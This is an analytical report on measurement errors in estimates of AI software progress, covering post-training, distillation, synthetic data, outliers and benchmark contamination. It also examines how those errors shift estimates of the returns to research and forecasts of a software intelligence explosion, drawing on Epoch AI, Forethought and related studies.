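Most compute figures leave out post-training, which is taking up a growing share of training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Suppose that post-training used a tenth as much compute as pre-training one year, and as much as pre-training the next. A record of pre-training alone would understate the growth in total compute by a factor of 2/1.1, or about 1.8. An estimate of 6× a year for software progress should then have been 3.3×. The error would be smaller if post-training's share of compute had changed little, because a constant share does not affect the growth rate.

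According to an Epoch AI newsletter post from September 2025, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Comparing only the two models' pre-training compute would overstate the reduction.

The amount of post-training compute would be uncertain even if the number of chips a developer used, and for how long, were known. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve between 5% and 20% of their theoretical speed, so the number of operations is uncertain by a factor of four.

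The gains from post-training are also hard to measure. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated them for early reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then calculated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They assumed that o1 was based on GPT-4o. Their estimate was about 9× on GPQA Diamond. Comparisons of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

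Ho and Berg attribute about half of this gain to reasoning at greater length when answering questions, rather than to more efficient training. For a tenfold gain, that would mean roughly 3× from longer reasoning and 3× from training. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Counting the full tenfold gain as training efficiency ignores the extra computation used to answer questions.

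The gain also depends on the task. For the version of Claude with the longest reasoning, it was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. They chose the pairs of models partly by guesswork. Newer GPT models also had better software as well as more compute, which may have made the fitted curve too steep and the estimated gain too small.

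Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because of gaps in their compute records, but leaving out such models can miss real progress. Including them made compute less important at the frontier, although it remained the largest factor. The scaling-law study also misses some progress, because its measure of text prediction captures little of what post-training adds.

### Distillation and synthetic data

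When a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, the records normally include only the compute used to train the student. They leave out the compute used to train the teacher and to produce those outputs.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, retained 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with only 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. By this count, distillation made training 33 times as efficient. Including the compute used to train BERT brings the total to 103%, which eliminates the saving. If developers distilled ten such models from BERT and divided BERT's training compute among them, each would account for 13%, a saving of about 8×. These totals leave out the compute BERT used to produce its outputs for distillation.

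Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A follower who can use an existing teacher only has to train the student, so the 33× saving is real. A leading developer has to train the teacher first. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for the leader's existing capabilities, but it cannot by itself produce a student more capable than its teacher.

Synthetic data raises the same issue. Generating it for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute exclude this, which would make phi-4 look 1.25 times as efficient as it was. The error is small, even though phi-4 is an extreme case, but the 25% doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated the data.

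The apparent gain from distillation varies widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1. On GPQA Diamond it scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1 and 25% for random guessing. An analyst who looked only at mathematics would conclude that distillation had reduced the compute needed by orders of magnitude, but Ho tentatively estimates that the reduction across a broad range of tasks is several-fold.

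Ho and colleagues found in the capability-index study that removing distilled models from the data made little difference, though one might expect it to lower the estimate. Their main estimate was 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them. This is only weak evidence that distillation does not matter, because developers often do not say whether they used it. For example, OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, then one of its leading models, from GPT-4.5.

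Developers sometimes train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. As this practice spreads, newer models use more training compute than their performance requires, so estimates of software progress based on training compute are too low. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score, but part of that fall comes from this extra training and from distillation, so estimates based on prices are too high.

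### Outliers and catch-up progress

Each score has only a few record-setting models, so a single inefficient one can distort the trend. This was the main objection to Scher's estimate of 57× a year. In an online discussion, a critic argued that the result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many observers believe that these companies used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient software. If so, later models could match them with far less compute without being much more advanced.

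Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but still thought this was a large change from removing two models, and suspected that Grok 3 alone was responsible.

The rates at individual thresholds are much less stable. Scher removed the record-setting models one at a time and recalculated each trend. At 10 points, the rate was 70× a year with all three record-setters, but removing one gave anything from 1.15× to about ten million×, depending on which it was. At 45 points, the trend begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less compute. Software cannot have improved that much in a week. The rate at 45 points stays above 3,000× a year whichever single model is removed, including Grok 3.

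Grok 4 produced an even more extreme estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 came out, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because the figure for its training compute was too uncertain.

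The critic also suggested reporting one rate for matching Grok or Llama and another for matching GPT, Claude or Gemini. But even without outliers, these trends measure catch-up progress, which can differ from progress at the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues show how much the estimate can depend on which developers are included. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Software gains common to all developers amounted to only 7.5×, and compute accounted for about 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models.

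Besides distilling existing models, followers can copy published methods. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release. But Ho doubts that such advantages fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Leading developers can also copy ideas from followers, and they have more compute for testing new ones.

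### Benchmarks

Benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models as scores approach the maximum. In the formula behind the capability index, a rise from 90% to 95% requires the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 68%. An analyst who treated the scores as a direct measure of capability would therefore underestimate recent progress. The index corrects for this effect, but Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks contain many errors, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

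Replacing old benchmarks with harder ones can also make older models look worse than they were. The index that Scher used gives a lot of weight to tasks that require models to use software tools, and few developers trained models for such tasks in 2023. In the scaling-law study, Ho and colleagues warned that researchers may have adopted more favourable testing methods over time, which would make progress look faster.

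The largest measured bias comes from training models for the kind of task in a benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models that had only been pre-trained. At equal compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

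The researchers then used a little compute to give every model the same additional training on similar questions. The gap fell to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. They also recreated the gap by giving the extra training only to some of the older models. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency had come from training on similar questions, which the older models could have received too.

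Software may still have been improving despite this result. Training on mathematics problems is progress if it also helps with other mathematics, and giving all models the same practice removes that benefit from the comparison. But in an estimate based on the original scores, a change in training data that takes little compute would appear as a large reduction in the pre-training compute that models need.

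Developers may also train on benchmark questions, often by accident, because the questions and answers are online. To check for this, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. Outsiders cannot run this check on a model whose training data is secret.

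Leaked questions may matter less than practice with the type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual format, where a model judges which answer is the most likely continuation of the text. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple-choice tests, newer models did much better than older ones. The newer models had probably improved at multiple-choice tests rather than memorised the answers.

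Developers seem to target some subjects more than others. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, the software gain common to all developers rose from 7.5× to 11×. The efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41× to 186×, which may mean that only some developers had focused on mathematics.

There is also evidence of gains that distillation and synthetic data cannot explain. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, from an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares three families of models on HellaSwag and shows an efficiency gain of more than tenfold without either technique. The oldest family is DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021. Each family used one training method at several sizes, so the comparison does not depend on a single model.

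## How do errors in output data affect the estimated returns to research?

The simplest estimate of the returns to research, r, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input, so an error in measured efficiency growth causes a proportional error in r. If software efficiency grows 20% faster than measured, the estimate of r should be 20% higher too.

Disagreements about software progress affect r less than they might seem to, because r is calculated from continuous growth rates. Raising the estimate of progress from 3× to 10× a year multiplies r by 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.30 / 1.10), not 3.3. In Epoch AI's February newsletter post, Anson Ho wrote that this change should raise estimates of r "several-fold", which overstates the effect.

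A factor of 2.1 can still reverse a forecast. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for AI in which software efficiency and research input both grow 3× a year, so r is 1. The table uses their growth rate for research input and varies only the growth rate of software efficiency.

| Software progress per year | Where the figure comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Low end of the scaling-law study's interval | 0.4 |
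| 2× | Low end of Ho's interval | 0.6 |
| 3× | Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 1.0 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.1 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's interval | 3.6 |

Cunningham and colleagues use r to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e. If r is 1, progress can keep accelerating if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or 15%. Their rough estimate is 9% per point, so they conclude that AI is below the threshold. Using another published estimate of software progress, 10× a year, would reverse that conclusion, because the threshold would fall to about 7%. However, the 9% is probably too high, because it comes from Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold productivity gain.

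### What a detailed record adds

Erdil and colleagues compared the simple ratio with a more careful method, using the public record of the chess program Stockfish. They had 255 data points for its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, measured in Elo, the chess rating system. Doubling the program's computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so they counted a version that was 99 points stronger as twice as efficient. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes.

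Software efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the ratio gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the law of motion described earlier to the whole record. They used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Their model allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fit gave 0.392 for λ, which measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and 0.476 for β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. Dividing λ by β gives an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is about a third of the one from the ratio, and is below 1 rather than above it.

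The two methods disagree because the ratio assumes steady growth. Under the law of motion, the annual percentage change in output's growth rate equals λ times the growth of input minus β times the growth of output. For Stockfish, the fitted model implies that this change averaged 0.392 × 23% − 0.476 × 55%, or about −17% a year. If growth were steady, a 23% annual rise in testing would support only 19% annual growth in efficiency. Much of the measured 55% came from easy gains early in the record, and using the ratio attributes them to the growth in testing.

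In the extreme case where a team of constant size keeps improving its software, output grows but annual input does not, so the ratio gives an infinite r. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio becomes accurate when input rises continuously and λ is large. Stockfish does not meet the second condition, because its λ is only 0.392. The ratio can also underestimate r, as it may have done in Davidson's calculation for computer vision.

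Even the Stockfish estimate is not precise enough to settle whether r is above 1. Its standard error of 0.15 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The estimate also depends on the kind of random variation in the model, and Erdil and colleagues say this choice can affect r substantially. They did find evidence that testing has some effect on progress (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the record, with and without an effect of testing. The version with the effect made the remaining data about 16 times as probable, which they considered only a slight advantage.

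The standard error also leaves out any error in converting Elo points to efficiency. If a doubling of computing time were worth 80 points instead of 99, efficiency would have grown about 24% faster, and r would be 24% higher. No statistical fit could reveal this mistake, because the model would match the rescaled data equally well with a lower β.

Estimates for AI have the same weakness, and their conversion factors are much less certain. In the capability-index study, for example, lowering k (the effect of compute on capability) from 0.20 to 0.12 would multiply r by about 1.7.

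### Estimates from a single growth rate

Most kinds of software have no record as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r from the ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
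| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as scheduling deliveries. The medians and intervals come from Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible before looking at the data, and uses the data to narrow it.

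Erdil and colleagues chose wide priors for λ and β, each with a median of 1 and a central 90% interval of 0.08 to 12.7. These priors imply a 90% interval for r of 0.027 to 37.5. For computer vision, a single observed growth rate narrowed the interval for r to between 0.82 and 2.42.

Much of this precision comes from assumptions. A single growth rate cannot show whether progress was steady or slowing down, so that information has to come from the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which steady growth in both input and output is typical. The simple ratio also assumes steady growth, which helps explain why most of the medians are close to the ratios. If they had known only Stockfish's average growth rate, the same method would probably have given an r well above 0.825.

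The prior also directly affects the medians, all four of which are closer to the prior's median of 1 than the corresponding ratios are. The largest proportional change is for linear programming, where progress was slowest. Erdil and colleagues note that, under their method, slow progress tends to count partly as evidence of diminishing returns.

The intervals also leave out errors in the data. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred that efficiency doubled every two years. They combined the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. If efficiency had actually doubled every three years, the ratio would fall from 4.17 to 2.8.

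Computer vision has two published estimates for both output and input. Erdil and colleagues used a doubling time of nine months, while Davidson used OpenAI's figure of 16 months. Their ratio also implies that research input grew by 64% a year, compared with the 20% that Davidson took from Besiroglu's dissertation. Combining these figures gives four values of r for the same field:

| | Input grows 64% a year | Input grows 20% a year |
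|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 4.6 |
| Efficiency doubles every 16 months | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The measurements cover slightly different years, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Changing only the output estimate moves r from 1.45 to the bottom of the 90% interval, while changing only the input estimate moves r far above the top. The interval covers the uncertainty within one model and one dataset, and Erdil and colleagues warn that it does not capture all the uncertainty.

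Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives the Stockfish estimate the most weight because Stockfish has the best data, and treats it as weak evidence against a runaway acceleration in AI software. The other four medians are all above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The threshold of 1 also applies only loosely to some of these fields. For example, the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs to learn a task, which is little direct evidence of how many AI researchers a stock of chips could support.

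More recent estimates are still uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. This analysis also measures research input by counting paper authors.

### When output and input grow together

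More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues also studied total factor productivity in the United States, using annual data for the 67 years from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%, so the ratio gives an r of 0.27. But the two series had a correlation of 0.974, which makes the effects of the two variables hard to separate, a problem called collinearity.

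Suppose that input and output both grow at perfectly steady rates. Extra researchers might speed up progress a lot (high λ) while each discovery makes the next one much harder (high β), or both effects might be weak. In either case the effects offset each other and growth stays steady, so we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of data points for separating λ from β by 1 − ρ². Here that gives 67 × (1 − 0.974²), so 67 years of data provide only about 3 effective data points.

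The resulting estimates are imprecise. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. Without such cases, r was about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06.

The data give a fairly precise estimate of r if we assume that more researchers raise productivity, but they provide little support for that assumption. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13).

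The same problem is likely in AI, where software efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of compute have all grown roughly exponentially. It matters most for forecasts of speed, which depend on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but the same speedup would take about 32 months. It is hard to rule out either case with the data. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% intervals run from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β.

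### Errors in research input

Input errors affect r as much as output errors do, but in the opposite direction. If research input grows twice as fast as measured, the true r is half the estimate.

The hardest choice is which research to count. Erdil and colleagues note that for a chess program, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a new field, a narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower r. This probably explains much of the gap between the two input figures for computer vision. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers were about both computer vision and deep learning (the use of large neural networks), which was still a small field in 2012.

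A narrow count can also leave out progress made elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues, who estimated research productivity in several industries, considered including the falling price of light. They decided against it because the price depended on advances in electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to measure all the relevant research. AI software similarly draws on work in programming tools, statistics and chip design. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out related fields does not distort r if those fields grow at the same rate as the ones included. There is no guarantee that they do.

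For AI companies, an analyst could count staff instead of authors. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew 2× to 3× a year. If staff were the only input and software improved 3× a year, r would be between 1.0 and 1.6. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and companies do not publish a breakdown.

Cause and effect may also run in both directions. A field that seems promising attracts more researchers, so fast progress can be the cause of high research input rather than the result. Depending on how people respond, this could make research look more or less productive than it is. Economists often address this by finding a variable that changes research input but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and did not find a suitable one.

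### Computing power as a missing input

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but headcounts leave it out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

To include this input, Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of human researchers, compute used in experiments, and compute used to run AI systems that do research. They weight each rate by that input's share of research spending. The justification is that a company trying to keep costs down will spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. If labour receives a third of the spending, for example, a 1% increase in labour should raise research effort by about a third of a percent.

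The companies have not published these shares, so Cunningham and colleagues could not calculate the average. They used a growth rate of 3× a year for both researchers and experiment compute and assumed that compute for AI researchers was still a small part of the total. That assumption may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If these systems accounted for 5% of research spending and continued to grow at that pace, total input would grow about 4.5× a year instead of 3×. An r of 2.1 would then fall to 1.5.

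If experiment compute has grown as fast as the number of researchers, leaving it out does not change the ratio, but an r of 2.1 would then describe what happens when researchers and compute grow together. Chan and colleagues are interested in a scenario where AI systems supply more and more research labour while the stock of chips stays fixed. If labour contributed a third of research effort, the r for that scenario would be only 0.7.

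The one-third share would change as AI labour became abundant. How it changed would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully, and labour's contribution grows as it becomes more plentiful. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute increasingly holds back research, and adding more labour achieves less and less.

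Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as wages and the price of compute changed. They got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What researchers need | Elasticity of substitution | Standard error, including data uncertainty | Interpretation |
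|---|---|---|---|
| A given amount of compute | 2.58 | 0.68 | Labour can largely replace compute |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.30 | Labour cannot replace compute |

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If researchers just need compute, this suggests that the two inputs can replace each other. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at close to their size became more expensive. If researchers need these experiments, the same data suggest that labour is of little use without them. The estimated elasticity of substitution in this case is −0.10, and although the model doesn't allow negative values, the estimate is within the margin of error of zero.

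Whitfill and Wu preferred the version with large experiments, but the data behind both versions are limited. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they multiplied each company's training compute by a fixed ratio taken from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The preferred version depends on the number of large experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a large training run. Fixing the ratio comes close to assuming that this number never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

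Whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs could matter more than the exact value of r. If they do, Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would not remove this limit, because they would make the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, so experiments may not have to grow this way.

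### The dispute over r for AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r for AI software is currently between about 1 and 4. They started from Erdil and colleagues' results and considered the one for computer vision, which had a median of 1.4, the most relevant. They also made a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, based on efficiency gains of 28% a year from a survey of algorithms and growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Davidson had previously calculated 2.5 from the same survey, using 10% for the growth of research input.

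Eth and Davidson then considered two reasons why these figures might be too low. They thought that counting gains from post-training and faster ways of running models, as well as from better training algorithms, could raise r by up to a factor of 2. Counting new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly double it again.

These are large adjustments. Doubling r for a given research input means doubling the continuous growth rate of output, which squares the yearly multiple. Software that improves 3× a year by the usual measures would have to improve 9× a year after one doubling and 81× a year after both. The 9× figure is close to Ho's best guess of 10×, but 81× is above the top of Ho's 80% interval. Ho's best guess already includes post-training, so applying the post-training adjustment to it would count those gains twice.

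Finally, Eth and Davidson considered what r would be if the stock of chips stopped growing. They reduced their range to about 0.5 to 2, which has 1 near its middle, partly because researchers could no longer buy chips to run more and larger experiments. Researchers would also have to keep searching for new methods at a scale that others had already explored, without the easy discoveries that each increase in compute may have made possible.

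Forethought also gives reasons why the reduction might be too large. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments. AI researchers might find more errors before running experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompts, or on software that helps a model use tools, usually requires little compute. Forethought doesn't measure how much any of these factors would change r, so the halving is a judgement.

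Ho's post discusses two objections to estimates of r for language models, one implying that r is higher and the other that it is lower. The estimates have generally assumed software progress of 3× a year, and Ho now thinks 10× is closer to the truth, which makes r higher. But some of the measured progress may have come from increases in compute, and counting that as the result of research makes r too high.

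The size of the second correction is unclear. In the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers described earlier, about half of the growth in efficiency disappeared when compute was held fixed. A forecaster could therefore halve r, or could instead subtract a fixed amount from the measured growth rate of efficiency. In one calculation from the same experiments, a developer who never changed its methods would still appear to gain 63% a year, a continuous rate of 0.49, just by using more compute. The table applies both approaches, assuming research input grows 3× a year.

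| Progress credited to research | r if software improves 3× a year | r if software improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| All except a rate of 0.49 a year | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Half of it | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If software improves 10× a year and half of that comes from compute, the two corrections almost cancel out. Subtracting a fixed amount leaves r well above 1. Experiments on such small models cannot show which approach is better. If much of the recent progress comes from better data, as Ho suspects, less of it depends on scale, but counting spending on data as research input would lower r for a different reason.

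The growth rates for software and research input must also cover the same years. If software progress sped up with the recent growth in post-training, which Ho considers possible, dividing the new rate by an older figure for research growth would overstate r. The companies have been hiring quickly, buying data and using AI systems for research over the same period, so research input may have grown faster as well.

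Historical data may not be enough to determine how much progress researchers could make with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough training compute. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them. But the paper points out that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They would have had less reason to look for methods that get more from a fixed amount of compute, so the lack of such methods in the historical record is only weak evidence that they are hard to find.

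## Which errors matter most, and which could better data reduce?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, a ninefold range, with a median of 1.2. The table lists four of the errors behind this range and shows how much r changes between the low and high ends of each.

| Source of error | Low and high ends | Factor between them |
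|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | 2× and 50× a year (Ho's 80% interval) | 5.6 |
| Method of estimating r | Full statistical fit and simple ratio, for Stockfish | 2.9 |
| Growth of research input | 20% and 42% a year, across three subfields of machine learning | 2.1 |
| Transfer from benchmarks to general AI | Half of the benchmark gain and all of it | 2 |
| For comparison: r for chips | 4.3 and 7.1, depending on the period | 1.7 |

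The factor in the first row is 5.6, not 25, because r depends on continuous growth rates (ln 50 / ln 2 = 5.6).

The table gives a rough order of importance, not a formal decomposition, because its ranges are of different kinds. One is a researcher's personal interval, another is the gap between two methods applied to a single chess program, and the factor for transfer is an untested judgement. The order of the three smaller software errors could easily change. In computer vision alone, the two published figures for input growth, 20% and 64%, differ by a factor of 3.2. The comparison with chips also understates the uncertainty for hardware, because it leaves out the choice of performance measure and the choice of which research to count.

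A rough calculation shows why output growth comes first. If the four software ranges were comparable and independent, combining them by adding the squares of their logarithms would give a range spanning a factor of about 10, close to Forethought's 9. Perfect data on output growth would reduce that factor to 4.4, while removing any one of the other errors would leave it above 7. But a range spanning a factor of 4.4 and centred on 1.2 still runs from about 0.6 to 2.5, so better output data alone would probably not show whether r is above 1.

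### Why scale dependence is a separate problem

Each row of the table concerns the value of a number in a model. Scale dependence means that the model itself may be wrong. The usual equation treats software efficiency as the result of research alone. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from innovations that save more compute in larger runs, efficiency also rises with training compute. With steady growth, the equation then needs another term:

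growth of software efficiency = r × growth of research input + s × growth of training compute

Here s is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more training compute. Many combinations of r and s fit the same history. For example, if software efficiency grows 10× a year, research input 3× and training compute 4.2×, then r = 2.1 and s = 0 fit, but so do r = 1.65 and s = 0.34.

If all three trends continue, both versions predict software progress of 10× a year. If training compute stops growing, one still predicts 10× and the other predicts 6×. Even perfect data on past efficiency could not show which version is right if compute and research grew together over that period.

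In Epoch AI's February newsletter post, Anson Ho calls the existing models of a software intelligence explosion heavily flawed for this reason. Even after allowing for faster software progress, Ho now thinks runaway acceleration is less likely than before, but doesn't think the limits on compute are strong enough to rule it out.

### The case for worrying more about inputs

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 analysis gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. In one of their calculations, a missing input matters more than the output data. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute made up 59% of the total. A more detailed calculation gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use 67%, which leaves a third of research effort to labour.

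If AI systems then supplied more and more labour on a fixed stock of chips, the relevant r would be a third of the usual value, and the central estimates would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. The usual r would have to exceed 3 for the reduced value to exceed 1. With research input growing 3× a year, that would require software progress of more than 27× a year, which is inside Ho's interval but well above Ho's best guess.

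This calculation assumes that labour can partly replace compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that if it cannot, the argument for runaway acceleration fails whatever the value of r. Errors in the output data would then have no bearing on whether the argument holds.

Which error matters most therefore depends on the forecast. If a forecast assumes that companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers as they have been, the growth of software efficiency matters most, and its range is the widest. If it assumes that AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, the role of compute is at least as important. The correction for the role of compute also goes in only one direction, so it doesn't average out as random errors in output might.

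### Two forecasts that depended on software progress

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson said that using an r of 2.5 for software instead of 1.25 would bring the forecast arrival of general AI forward by about three years. Doubling r has a fairly small effect because software is only one of the three factors in effective compute.

For example, Davidson expected spending on software research to grow by 25% a year once governments and companies recognised AI's economic value. With r at 1.25, software efficiency would then grow by 31% a year. Spending on the largest training run would grow by 97% a year at first and by 22% later. The table adds these rates to the recent 25% growth in price-performance, leaving out the help AI would give to research.

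| Phase | Growth of effective compute, r = 1.25 | Growth of effective compute, r = 2.5 | Time for a 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows quickly | 153% | 184% | 6.0 or 5.0 years |
| Spending grows slowly | 78% | 109% | 12 or 8.5 years |

Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, but Davidson would not have been surprised by a gap of tenfold or a hundred-millionfold. At the slower rate of 78% a year, the smaller of those two gaps would take 3 years to cross and the larger would take 24. Uncertainty about the size of the gap matters more for the speed of this transition than the choice between the two values of r, and measuring software progress better would not reduce that uncertainty.

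A larger error affected *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose median date for general AI was in the 2050s. Most forecasters now expect it much sooner. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the difference to software, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but by the later figures it grew 10.7×. Physical compute grew somewhat faster than they expected, and software improved 3.0× a year instead of about 1.3×.

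On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Effective compute growing 3.6× a year takes 10.8 years to rise a millionfold. Correcting only the software figure reduces this to 6.5 years, and correcting the other figures too reduces it to 5.8. When Crox put the later figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that software had received the least attention of any part of the forecast. Alexander thinks Cotra should have raised the ImageNet rate, not lowered it, because researchers had already found the obvious savings on that task, while the frontier still had a lot of room for improvement.

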